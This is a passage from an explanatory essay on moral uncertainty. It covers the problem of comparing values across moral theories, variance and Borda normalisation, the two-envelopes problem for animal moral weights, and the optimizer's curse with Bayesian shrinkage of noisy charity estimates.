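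She might instead be uncertain at every level. Sepielli concedes that she may then have to take a leap of faith. But he thinks the rules will probably agree more and more about what to do, even if she never finds out which of them is correct. If they agree only in part, for instance that she should choose A or B rather than anything else, that would still be useful guidance.

Trammell proved a result of this kind in 2021. Under assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moderately strong, the rules a person takes seriously converge in how they rank her options as she moves up the levels, so at some point she can be certain which option is best. In a simplified model, one rule gives an option a score of 40, another gives it 80, and she finds the two rules equally likely. At the next level she considers two ways to combine these scores. One takes their average, which is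 60. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between that average and the lowest score, which gives 50. If she is unsure which method is right and applies both again to the new scores, she gets 55 and 52.5, and after that 53.75 and about 53.1. The gap shrinks by three-quarters each time, and the scores approach 53⅓. If every rule gave the alternative a score of 45, she could be sure that the first option was better without deciding how cautious to be.

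The model works only because the methods always bring the scores closer together. If one method always took the lowest score and the other always took the highest, the scores would stay at 40 and 80. The model also requires every rule to score options in numbers that are comparable across rules. Someone who doubts that moral theories share a scale will have the same doubt about the rules for choosing between them.

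## Can values from different moral theories be put on one scale?

Many philosophers regard comparing values across moral theories as the most serious problem for MEC. According to MacAskill and colleagues, John Broome called the problem "devastating" and Derek Parfit called it "fatal." If Hedden is right that nobody can compare the stakes across theories, MEC cannot add their values together. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some of these comparisons are easy, and that people can still take their moral doubts into account when a comparison fails.

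### Why an average needs a shared unit

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* points out that 9 inches and 14 degrees Celsius have no meaningful average. An expected value across moral theories may be just as meaningless, because each theory's numbers come from that theory alone.

The numbers usually come from the way a theory ranks risky options. Suppose, on some theory, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Then saving the first person must add as much value as saving the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of risky options satisfies certain axioms, comparisons like this determine the relative sizes of all the differences in value between options. The result is an interval scale, like the Celsius scale. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so if c(A) correctly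 represents a theory, so does k · c(A) + m, for any positive k and any m.

The choice of zero does no harm. Under MEC, A beats B if this sum is positive:

Σ P(T) · [c_T(A) − c_T(B)]

Adding m to all of a theory's scores leaves the difference in brackets unchanged. But multiplying the scores by k makes the differences between them k times as large. This can reverse the result, as in the lottery example, and nothing in the theory determines k.

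Ittay Nissan-Rozen made this argument in a 2015 paper against moral hedging. He also gave a counterexample meant to show that nobody can plausibly take both moral and empirical uncertainty into account. It relies on a dominance principle, roughly the rule that an option is better overall if it is better in every possible case. Such principles can conflict when people are unsure about both facts and values.

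In an invented example, a charity director finds two moral views equally likely. One rates a risky plan by its average result, while the other, more cautious view rates it by the midpoint between its average and worst results. She can choose a safe plan worth 5 on both views, or a risky plan whose value depends on whether the year is dry or wet, which are equally likely.

| Risky plan | Plain view | Cautious view | Average of the two views |
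|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Wet year | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Rating before the weather is known | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

On each view, the safe plan is better, scoring 5 against 4.5 for the risky plan. But if she averages the two views separately for each kind of year, the risky plan is better in both dry and wet years. There would be no conflict if both views used plain averages.

MacAskill and colleagues don't find Nissan-Rozen's argument compelling. They think that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how cautious morality requires her to be, should not accept his dominance principle. The charity director could rate each plan on each view, then average across the views and choose the safe plan. She would still need a reason to think that a 5 on one view is the same size as a 5 on the other.

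### Common ground between theories

Some moral views seem easy to compare. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about human welfare but only one counts animal welfare, it is natural to assume that saving a human life matters equally on both, which gives them a shared unit. Jacob Ross and Sepielli suggested extending this idea to other pairs of theories by finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both.

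The difficulty is saying when the difference in value between two options is the same size on two theories. Sepielli once proposed a test with three options, A, B and C. Under this test, the gap between A and B is the same size on both theories if they agree about how it compares with the gap between B and C.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Under utilitarianism, saving one of them adds 9 units of value. Under a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length, it adds √25 − √16 = 1 unit. Both theories imply that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so by Sepielli's test, 1 prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are both 64, saving one of them still adds 9 utilitarian units but adds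 only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units, so 1 prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

Tarsney looks for shared kinds of reasons instead of shared gaps. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, then other things being equal, beauty should matter equally on both. This can go wrong too. Suppose a person divides her credence among three theories:

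- On one, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge.
- On another, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty.
- On the last, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

If each good kept its value from theory to theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure, which is a contradiction. Tarsney answers that a good can change in value between theories, but only if the person has a belief that explains the change. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what is in dispute, because a skeptic denies that she needs any beliefs about how theories compare.

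The skeptic's reply is less convincing when someone has only one moral doubt. Susan, the doctor with one dose of a drug, is sure that her human patient's welfare counts but unsure whether a chimpanzee's does. It would be odd for her to think that the value of the human's welfare might depend on whether the chimpanzee's counts.

Hedden's main example is a harder case, comparing total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. A policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from h to h/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion × h to 12 billion × h, a gain of 6 billion × h, while the average would fall by h/2. If a unit of total happiness is worth a unit of average happiness, the gain is 12 billion times as large as the loss. A person would then have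 to be more than 99.99999999% sure of average utilitarianism to reject the policy.

Total and average utilitarianism agree about a world with only one person, where the total and the average are the same. But if that world is used to set the common unit, total utilitarianism dominates choices about large populations. If the theories were matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism would determine the choice almost every time. Hedden concludes that the problem has no solution.

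MacAskill and colleagues argue that a comparison isn't necessarily wrong just because one theory dominates the result. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected value until physicists ruled it out, but this was no reason to think that the end of the world would be less bad. They are right, but the analogy doesn't help anyone choose between a world of one person and a world of 10¹⁰⁰. Hedden's example shows that common ground sometimes fails to supply a unit, but it doesn't show that Susan lacks one.

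### A scale outside the theories

MacAskill and colleagues think that a universal scale makes comparisons possible even between theories with nothing in common. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. According to absolutism about mass, each object has a mass of its own, which explains how it compares with other objects. A world just like this one except that everything has twice the mass would therefore be a different world. Comparativists think the basic facts are relations between objects, such as one being twice as massive as another, so for them it makes no sense to imagine such a world. If choiceworthiness is like mass on the absolutist view, two theories could agree about the relative sizes of all the differences in choiceworthiness between options, but everything might matter twice as much on one theory as on the other.

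They give the example of a woman who thinks her family's welfare matters more than strangers' because of her relationships with her family, but then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have concluded that relationships never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might have concluded that she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter more than she thought. She would rank all her options in the same order either way, but it would be fitting for her to feel disappointed only in the first case. If she were also unsure about some rival theory, the second view would carry more weight against that theory under MEC than the first would.

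Even if this is right about what makes a comparison true, she still needs to know which comparisons are true. MacAskill and colleagues say she should decide this as she would other moral questions, using intuitions and arguments. For example, a version of prioritarianism that gives a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country about as much weight as utilitarianism does is more plausible than one that gives it a million times as much. So she should divide her credence among versions with different units, and can then apply MEC to all of them.

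Averaging the possible exchange rates creates another difficulty. Suppose she thinks a prioritarian unit is worth either 0.1 or 10 utilitarian units, at even odds. On average, it is worth 5.05 utilitarian units, but by the same reasoning a utilitarian unit is worth 5.05 prioritarian units. The two units can't each be worth about five times the other. She has to know which unit stays the same size on the universal scale while the other varies, and she can't work this out from the possible ratios alone.

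Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that people could avoid the problem by leaving theories out. On her proposal, a person assigns credences directly to claims about how choiceworthy an option really is, whatever the true morality turns out to be. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which is sympathetic to this approach, gives the formula as

E(A) = Σ P(the true choiceworthiness of A is λ) · λ

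where λ runs over the possible values, and people define these values by comparing the options with one another. For example, someone deciding what to have for dinner could set a lentil stew at 0 and breaking a small promise at −10. If she gives a credence of 0.7 to fish being worth 1 and 0.3 to its being worth −20, fish has an expected value of 0.7 − 6 = −5.3, and she should have the stew.

This matches how people often think, since few consult a complete moral theory when deciding what to eat. But the example assumes that breaking a promise is equally bad whether or not fish matter. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that Carr's method doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons of value, because that need can arise for any moral hypotheses, even those about a single question, such as whether a fish's suffering is as bad as a human's.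 Aboodi still thinks that people can use the method.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach is to choose the units by a statistical rule. Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. The choice of rule can change what a person should do.

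Suppose she has a credence of 0.48 in Theory 1 and 0.52 in Theory 2, and has four options. Both theories' scores already run from 0 to 1, so their ranges are equal and she only needs to multiply the scores by her credences. To equalize the variances, she divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) before weighting by credence. Theory 1's mean score is 0.25, so its variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875 and its standard deviation is about 0.433. Theory 2's standard deviation is 0.5.

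| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.433 = 1.11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.5 = 1.04 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.5 = 1.04 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should choose B or C if the two theories are scaled to have equal ranges, but A if they are scaled to have equal variances. Theory 2 divides the options evenly into good and bad, so its variance is high for its range. Equalizing the variances therefore shrinks the gaps between its values relative to those in Theory 1.

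The case for variance is that it gives equally probable theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with ranges by imagining someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value has limits. On that theory, the best possible outcome is as good as saving 10 billion lives, and the worst is as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Her remaining 1% credence is in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or terribly wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible choices, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as the worst outcome is on the utilitarian one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

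Owen Cotton-Barratt proved two results that support using variance to put theories on one scale. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the nearest such point is a natural measure of its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. The second result measures influence by how much a theory gains, by its own standards, when a person's credence in it rises slightly. If she starts with no idea how she will divide her credence among the theories, only equal variances make this gain the same for every theory.

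But variance depends on which options are listed. If we remove D, both theories have the same standard deviation over the remaining three options, and B and C beat A by 0.52 to 0.48. Nobody was going to choose D, so it seems strange that removing it should change the result. Splitting an option can have a similar effect. If there are two ways of doing A and each counts as a separate option, the standard deviations are again equal, and A loses.

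MacAskill and colleagues deal with splitting by giving each option a size. If A has a size of one quarter, its two versions have one eighth each, and the variance stays the same. This doesn't solve the problem of D disappearing. Calculating the variance over all conceivable options would, but nobody knows how to do that, so they use only the options available in each choice and accept the odd result, though they aren't confident about this.

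The more basic objection is that theories, unlike voters, can't be treated unfairly, so if more is at stake on one theory than on another, the calculation should reflect that. The two versions of utilitarianism that differ only about animals show the problem with equalizing ranges. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 if only humans count, and 500 if each animal counts half as much as a human. Equalizing the two theories' ranges over this world, the same world without the animals, and an empty world means dividing the second theory's scores by five. The humans are then worth only 20 on that theory, so someone who comes to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as before.

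MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection, so they recommend equalizing variances only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. This restriction makes the rule more plausible, but a person has to know that the theories can't be compared before she uses it. If they can be compared and she just doesn't know how, equalizing the variances amounts to guessing.

### Theories that only rank or forbid

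None of this helps with a theory that doesn't provide an interval scale. MacAskill and colleagues think Immanuel Kant's ethics may be an example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask which gap is larger.

For theories that only rank options, they recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the person's credence in that theory. In their example, Jason chooses among three job applicants: A, a single mother with no other prospects; B, the best qualified; and C, a young Black man from a poor background.

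| Moral view | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A | B | C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B | C | A |
| Consequentialism | 40% | C | A | B |

A scores 30 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 100, B scores 90, and C scores 110, so Jason should hire C. But B is better than C on views in which he has 60% credence, so if A withdraws, he should hire B. As with equal variances, his choice changes when he loses an applicant he wasn't going to hire.

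The Borda rule also assumes that every step down a ranking is the same size. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects to assigning sizes to these steps, since a theory that only ranks options gives no support for them. It also doubts that such theories deserve any credence. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. A theory that only ranked these options would put them in that order, but it would absurdly leave open whether giving $4,999 is much closer in value to giving $5,000 than to bombing a school.

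It suggests that theories like Kant's may have vague gaps in value between options, rather than no gaps. Similarly, a sensible person asked for Chile's latitude gives a range, because the country stretches from about 17 to 56 degrees south. A set of different scales could represent such a theory, which would include only what is true on all of them. But this may give a person very little guidance. If one of her theories only ranks options, most of the decision rules she could use with such sets would rule out an option only when some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

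Some moral codes don't rank options. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which forbid certain acts without assigning numbers to them or ranking violations by severity. He thinks such codes matter because many people give them some credence, and anyone who does can't apply MEC.

### How much would you want it if the theory were true?

Makins's solution is to stop taking numbers from the theories. Instead of asking how much value an option has according to a theory, a person should ask how much she would desire the option, supposing the theory were true. If d(A | T) is the answer, she should choose the option with the highest expected desirability:

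ED(A) = Σ P(T) · d(A | T)

Suppose someone is deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings badly. She gives some credence to the view that she should do whatever makes him happiest, and some to an absolute ban on lying. The ban doesn't assign numerical values to her options, but she can imagine that it is correct and ask herself how much she would then want to be honest. She already does something similar when she weighs the environmental harm of a flight against its convenience. Her answers all describe how strongly she wants something, so they share a scale even if the theories don't.

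This can reverse the result in Makins's lottery example, where MEC favors the malaria charity by 424 to 40. Suppose the winner loves her family so much that, even when she imagines the impartial view is true, she would want to give to the charity only to degree 80 and to her family to degree 60. On the family view, the numbers are still 40 for the charity and 60 for her family.

Charity: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56

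Family: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 60

She should now give the money to her family. Makins doesn't think this makes her irrational. His rule is about choosing effective means to one's ends, and people's ends include more than morality. Under this rule, a high-stakes theory also doesn't automatically decide what she should do, because she doesn't have to want what it favors in proportion to the stakes.

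Richard Bradley's work on conditional attitudes suggests an objection. He regards a supposition as a standpoint from which a person evaluates options, and he thinks it makes sense to compare options only from a single standpoint. Makins replies that people compare options across standpoints all the time. Bradley himself says that he might want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy. People also compare probabilities under different suppositions, such as the chance of rain in London if it rains in Leeds and the chance that someone has tuberculosis if a test is positive.

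Those replies show that the comparison is meaningful, but it is still harder to make in moral cases than in choices that depend on the weather. Someone can test how much more she wants a sunny day at the beach than a rainy one by asking what she would pay for a forecast or the right to a refund. She has no similar check on her answers about moral theories, because nobody will ever confirm that a theory such as utilitarianism is true.

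A more serious worry is that Makins's rule doesn't answer the lottery winner's question, which was what she should do with the money given her moral doubts. A person who cares little about morality can follow the rule perfectly while ignoring most of those doubts. Makins accepts this and says that others may still criticize such a person on moral grounds. But someone who cares only about doing right gets less help from the rule. She would want her desires to match what is at stake on each theory, so she would have to ask how much a broken promise matters if Kant is right compared with a lost life if utilitarianism is right. She could get usable numbers from how strongly she feels about each, but she wouldn't know whether they were the right ones.

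### The two-envelopes problem

Estimates of moral weights can also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose someone thinks that an animal's welfare counts for either 0.01 or 1 of a human's, at even odds. In human units, the animal's expected weight is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. In animal units, a human counts for either 100 animals or 1, with an average of 50.5, so an animal is worth about 1/50.5, or 0.02, of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25. If she can help either one human or ten animals, she should help the animals according to the first calculation and the human according to the second.

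Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, noted that this resembles an old puzzle about money. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other. A person picks one and may then switch. If hers contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, for an average of 1.25x, so she should switch. But by the same reasoning, she should then switch back. A common explanation of the error is that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, she gains $10 by switching from the $10 envelope and loses $10 by switching from the $20 one, so on average she gains nothing.

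Tomasik's version compares two elephants with one human. One moral theory counts all individuals equally, and another counts them in proportion to their neurons. Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, so the two elephants together are worth either twice as much as the human or half as much. If both theories are equally likely, the elephants are worth 1.25 times as much as the human on average when value is measured in humans, but the human is worth 1.25 times as much as the elephants when it is measured in elephants. In the money puzzle, we can find the mistake by counting in dollars. Tomasik thinks the moral version has no such solution, because moral theories have no common unit like dollars.

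The original example shows what is missing. Each of these ways of filling in the numbers fits the same two ratios:

| | Human welfare fixed | Animal welfare fixed |
|---|---|---|
| If the animal counts for 0.01 | Human 1, animal 0.01 | Human 100, animal 1 |
| If the animal counts for 1 | Human 1, animal 1 | Human 1, animal 1 |
| Average | Human 1, animal 0.505 | Human 50.5, animal 1 |

To choose between the columns, she has to know what she would conclude if she learned that the animal counted for only 0.01. She might decide that the animal mattered less than she had thought, or that humans mattered more.

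In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct large charitable grants, described how this problem affects a funder undecided between a view that counts chickens and one that counts only people. If the funder measures value in human lives improved, even a modest credence in the first view could send a large share of the money to chickens. But a modest credence in the second view could send nearly all of it to people if the unit is chicken lives improved. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

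In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities published estimates of how widely welfare can vary in several farmed species, from an animal's worst experiences to its best, relative to a human range set at 1. The estimates also allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| Animal | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
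| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The top of the range for chickens is more than 400 times the bottom, so the choice of unit could greatly change an average. The project's method is meant to avoid this problem. It assumes that only pleasure and pain matter and uses evidence from brains and behavior to estimate how much an animal can feel, so its uncertainty is mostly about facts rather than about what matters. In every model, a human counts for 1 and not existing as a creature with welfare counts for 0.

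Defenders of the human unit say that people know from their own experience how bad pain is, but not how much of it animals feel. A pricked finger hurts just as much whichever theory of consciousness is true. When scientists revised their estimate of the neurons in a human brain from 100 billion to about 86 billion, nobody had reason to think that headaches mattered less. On this view, learning that chickens suffer intensely would mean that there is more suffering in the world than we thought, but it wouldn't change how much human pain matters. With the animal unit, any chance that chickens feel nothing also makes the average ratio of human to chicken welfare infinite or undefined, because it involves dividing by zero.

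Critics object that a group that uses its own members as the unit of moral weight will favor outsiders. Suppose that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, and that a human crew and an alien crew have time to save only one person, either a human or an alien. The humans think there is a 50% chance that an alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. If a human's weight is 1, the alien's expected weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025, so the humans want to save the alien. The aliens reason in the same way and want to save the human. The critics think that both crews should value the two lives equally because the situation looks symmetrical.

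One reply is that the crews have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience from the inside. Critics respond by imagining someone who has lost all memory of what pleasure and pain are like. She has no reason to favor humans or aliens, so she would accept a penny to favor humans. Once she has felt pain and uses it as her unit, aliens seem more important on average, and she would pay two pennies to switch back. She would then have lost a penny for nothing, even though she could have predicted the switch.

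A Bayesian could answer that she should have had a prior about how intense her own experience would be, and updated it on what she felt. Suppose the two possibilities are those in the right-hand column of the earlier table, with the animal's welfare fixed at 1 and the human's at either 1 or 100. If she could tell from her own pain which was true, she would know the animal's relative weight exactly and would not need to average. If the left-hand column is right, her pain is the same in both cases and gives her no information about the animal, so its expected weight remains 0.505. The human unit is therefore justified if the intensity of human experience doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. Critics say that nobody using the human unit has worked out such a prior, and some doubt that it makes sense to have one about how much experiences matter.

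That defense also works only for doubts about what animals feel. Someone may be sure that a chicken suffers as much as a person would, yet suspect that suffering matters less in a simpler mind. Her own pain is no evidence about that, so she again has to compare moral theories. The same problem can arise without animals. Suppose she thinks a certain pleasure is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as getting something she wants. Each is then worth 1.25 times the other on average, when the other is used as the unit. She has direct experience of both, so she can't choose a unit just by picking the one she knows best.

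## How should a noisy estimate of value be corrected?

Even if moral theories share a scale, someone who applies MEC has to estimate most of the values on it. Some of her estimates will be too high and others too low. Even if she has no tendency to err in one direction, she is likely to have overestimated the option that looks best to her, which is the one she will choose.

### The optimizer's curse

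Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0. A person estimates the value of each, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. Since every option is worth 0, she should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

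Each of her estimates is unbiased, meaning that if she made it many times, the average would be the true value. But the highest of her estimates is still too high on average (Ben-Haim 2020, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*), because a lucky error helps put an option at the top. Suppose two options are worth 0, and a coin toss for each determines whether she estimates it at +1 or −1. Three of the four equally likely combinations include at least one +1, so the higher estimate is +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. The effect grows with the number of options. With thirty equally good ones, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations (Muehlhauser 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

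Real options usually differ in value, which reduces the problem because a much better option can rank first even if its value isn't overestimated. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced values. Most of the disappointment figures they first published were too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct ones. The gaps between the options' values are in standard deviations of the error.

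| Gap between neighboring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22, which is how far the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option on average. But the estimate should be compared with the value of the option the decision-maker actually picks, which is sometimes a worse one. Including those mistakes adds 0.32, for a total of 0.54.

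Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that if all the person's estimates are equally reliable and she knows nothing else about the options, she can't do better than pick the one with the highest estimate. Her mistake is to expect it to be worth as much as she estimated. This can still lead her to choose badly if she has an alternative of known value. In the first example, she might give up a sure gain of 0.5 for an option that she estimates at 0.85 but that is really worth nothing.

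When some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate is often the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator comparing 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the 15 well-studied charities and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. Although the speculative charities were no better on average, one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of runs, and it was usually worse than the top well-studied charity. A funder who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the charity with the highest estimate.

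### Weighing the estimate against a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism." Let v be the true value of an option. Suppose that before a person makes her estimate, her credences about v follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². Her estimate x is v plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, her posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

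exp[−(v − m)² / 2τ²] · exp[−(x − v)² / 2σ²]

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents, and the sum is again quadratic in v. The posterior is therefore another normal distribution, with its mean at its peak. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(m − v) / τ² + (x − v) / σ² = 0

Solving for v gives

Posterior mean = (m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

So the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The same formula can be written as

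Posterior mean = m + w · (x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here w is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that she should keep. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes this formula as a standard baseline in large-scale online experiments.

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 can mean very different things:

| Standard deviation of the error | Fraction kept (w) | Posterior mean |
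|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | about 0.1 |

In titotal's simulation, the evaluator should keep 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8 of each estimate for the well-studied charities, but only 0.2 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity therefore has to score four times as high to count the same. With this correction, the evaluator picks a well-studied charity 90% of the time. The discount depends on how large the error is relative to the spread of true effects. If the speculative charities' true effects were four times as spread out, as their errors are, the evaluator should keep 0.8 of their estimates too.

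The correction also removes the expected disappointment. Suppose the true values of three options come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.2 on average. The correction halves it to 0.6, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. This works because a posterior mean is the average true value of all the options with the same estimate. Choosing the highest estimate adds no further bias, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior means already take into account.

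These corrections all require a prior. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes the Bayesian remedy partly because people may have no good way to choose one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the remedy meant to be less sensitive to that choice.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

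In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky argued that donors often skip this correction. A donor admits that her estimate of a charity's value is very rough, but thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she treats it as the charity's expected value. Someone who reasons this way has no preference for good evidence over bad. If she could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but made a wild guess that giving the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives, she would have to let the child drown.

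His simplest example is about restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, although the first is higher. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by using the formula

Score = n/(n + k) · R + k/(n + k) · C

where n is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average for all beers on the site (then 3.66), and k was 10. In effect, every beer started with ten average reviews. A beer with three 5-star reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

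This is the normal formula in another form. If individual reviews of the same beer have variance s² around its true quality, an average of n reviews has an error variance of s²/n. Then

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n) = n / (n + s²/τ²)

So k should equal s²/τ², the variance among reviews of one beer divided by the variance in true quality among beers. Karnofsky notes that BeerAdvocate gave no justification for setting k at 10. The choice can change the ranking. With k = 10, a beer with ten 5-star reviews scores 4.33 and ranks below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.5, which scores 4.46. With k = 1, the first beer would rank higher, scoring 4.88 against 4.50.

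Some donors realize that their estimates are too optimistic and multiply them by, say, 10% to be safe. Karnofsky objects that the right discount depends on how large the error is. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone's estimate X is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. The posterior mean is then

X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. In this model, a person should therefore give less weight to a claim the more extravagant it is, if the support for it is this poor. But if she always multiplied by 10%, a larger claim would always count for more. (Karnofsky used the formula to answer Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about implausible claims with enormous stakes that a later section discusses.)

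He doesn't recommend that donors calculate the correction precisely. He thinks formulas leave out too much of what people know, so he relies heavily on intuition and gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, agreed in the comments. He had meant the mathematics to show that raw estimates are misleading, and thought it would be much harder to use for precise corrections.

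Another commenter replied that some charitable projects may be many orders of magnitude better than others, and that intuition often misses such differences. This is a serious objection, given how little the numbers mattered to people in the kidney stone experiment. The optimizer's curse also applies to intuitive judgments. As titotal points out, someone who ranks charities by gut feeling is still choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, and the noise may be worse. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a stronger case against taking rough estimates literally than for adjusting them by intuition.

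### Which numbers need a discount?

Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky's target was the use of raw estimates in place of correctly calculated expected values. Some readers had taken him to be arguing against maximizing expected value itself. Ord gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test. The best forecast of her score on a second test is lower, because the average is 100 and such a high score was probably partly luck. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.9, the forecast is 145. That forecast already accounts for luck, so there is no reason to lower it again.

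The confusion arises partly because "unbiased" can mean two things. A raw estimate is unbiased in that the estimates for options truly worth 4 average 4. A posterior mean is unbiased in a second sense, that options with a posterior mean of 4 are truly worth 4 on average. Neither implies the other. For example, if the prior has a mean of 0, and the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, options truly worth 4 have an average posterior mean of only 2, which can make the correction look too pessimistic. But a person making a choice knows her estimate and not the true value, so she needs an estimate that is unbiased in the second sense.

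If she has combined her prior and her evidence correctly, the posterior mean is already closer to the prior mean because the evidence was weak, so she shouldn't discount it again. She may still be very uncertain about the option's value, but under MEC an uncertain option with a posterior mean of 5 is as good as one that is certainly worth 5. Someone who prefers the certain option is being cautious about risk, not correcting an error.

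It can be hard to tell whether a number is a posterior mean or a raw estimate. In an earlier example, someone gave even odds to two possible moral weights for an animal, which made its expected weight 0.505 in human units. If those odds are her considered credences given everything she knows, 0.505 is a posterior mean and needs no discount. If she just averaged the views of the last two authors she read, it is a raw estimate.

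One test of whether an estimate has been corrected is whether the person who made it expects further investigation to lower it. New evidence can move a posterior mean up or down, but a coherent person can't expect the mean to fall on average, because she should already have lowered it. Karnofsky reports that the more closely GiveWell examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found, which suggests that those estimates were uncorrected.

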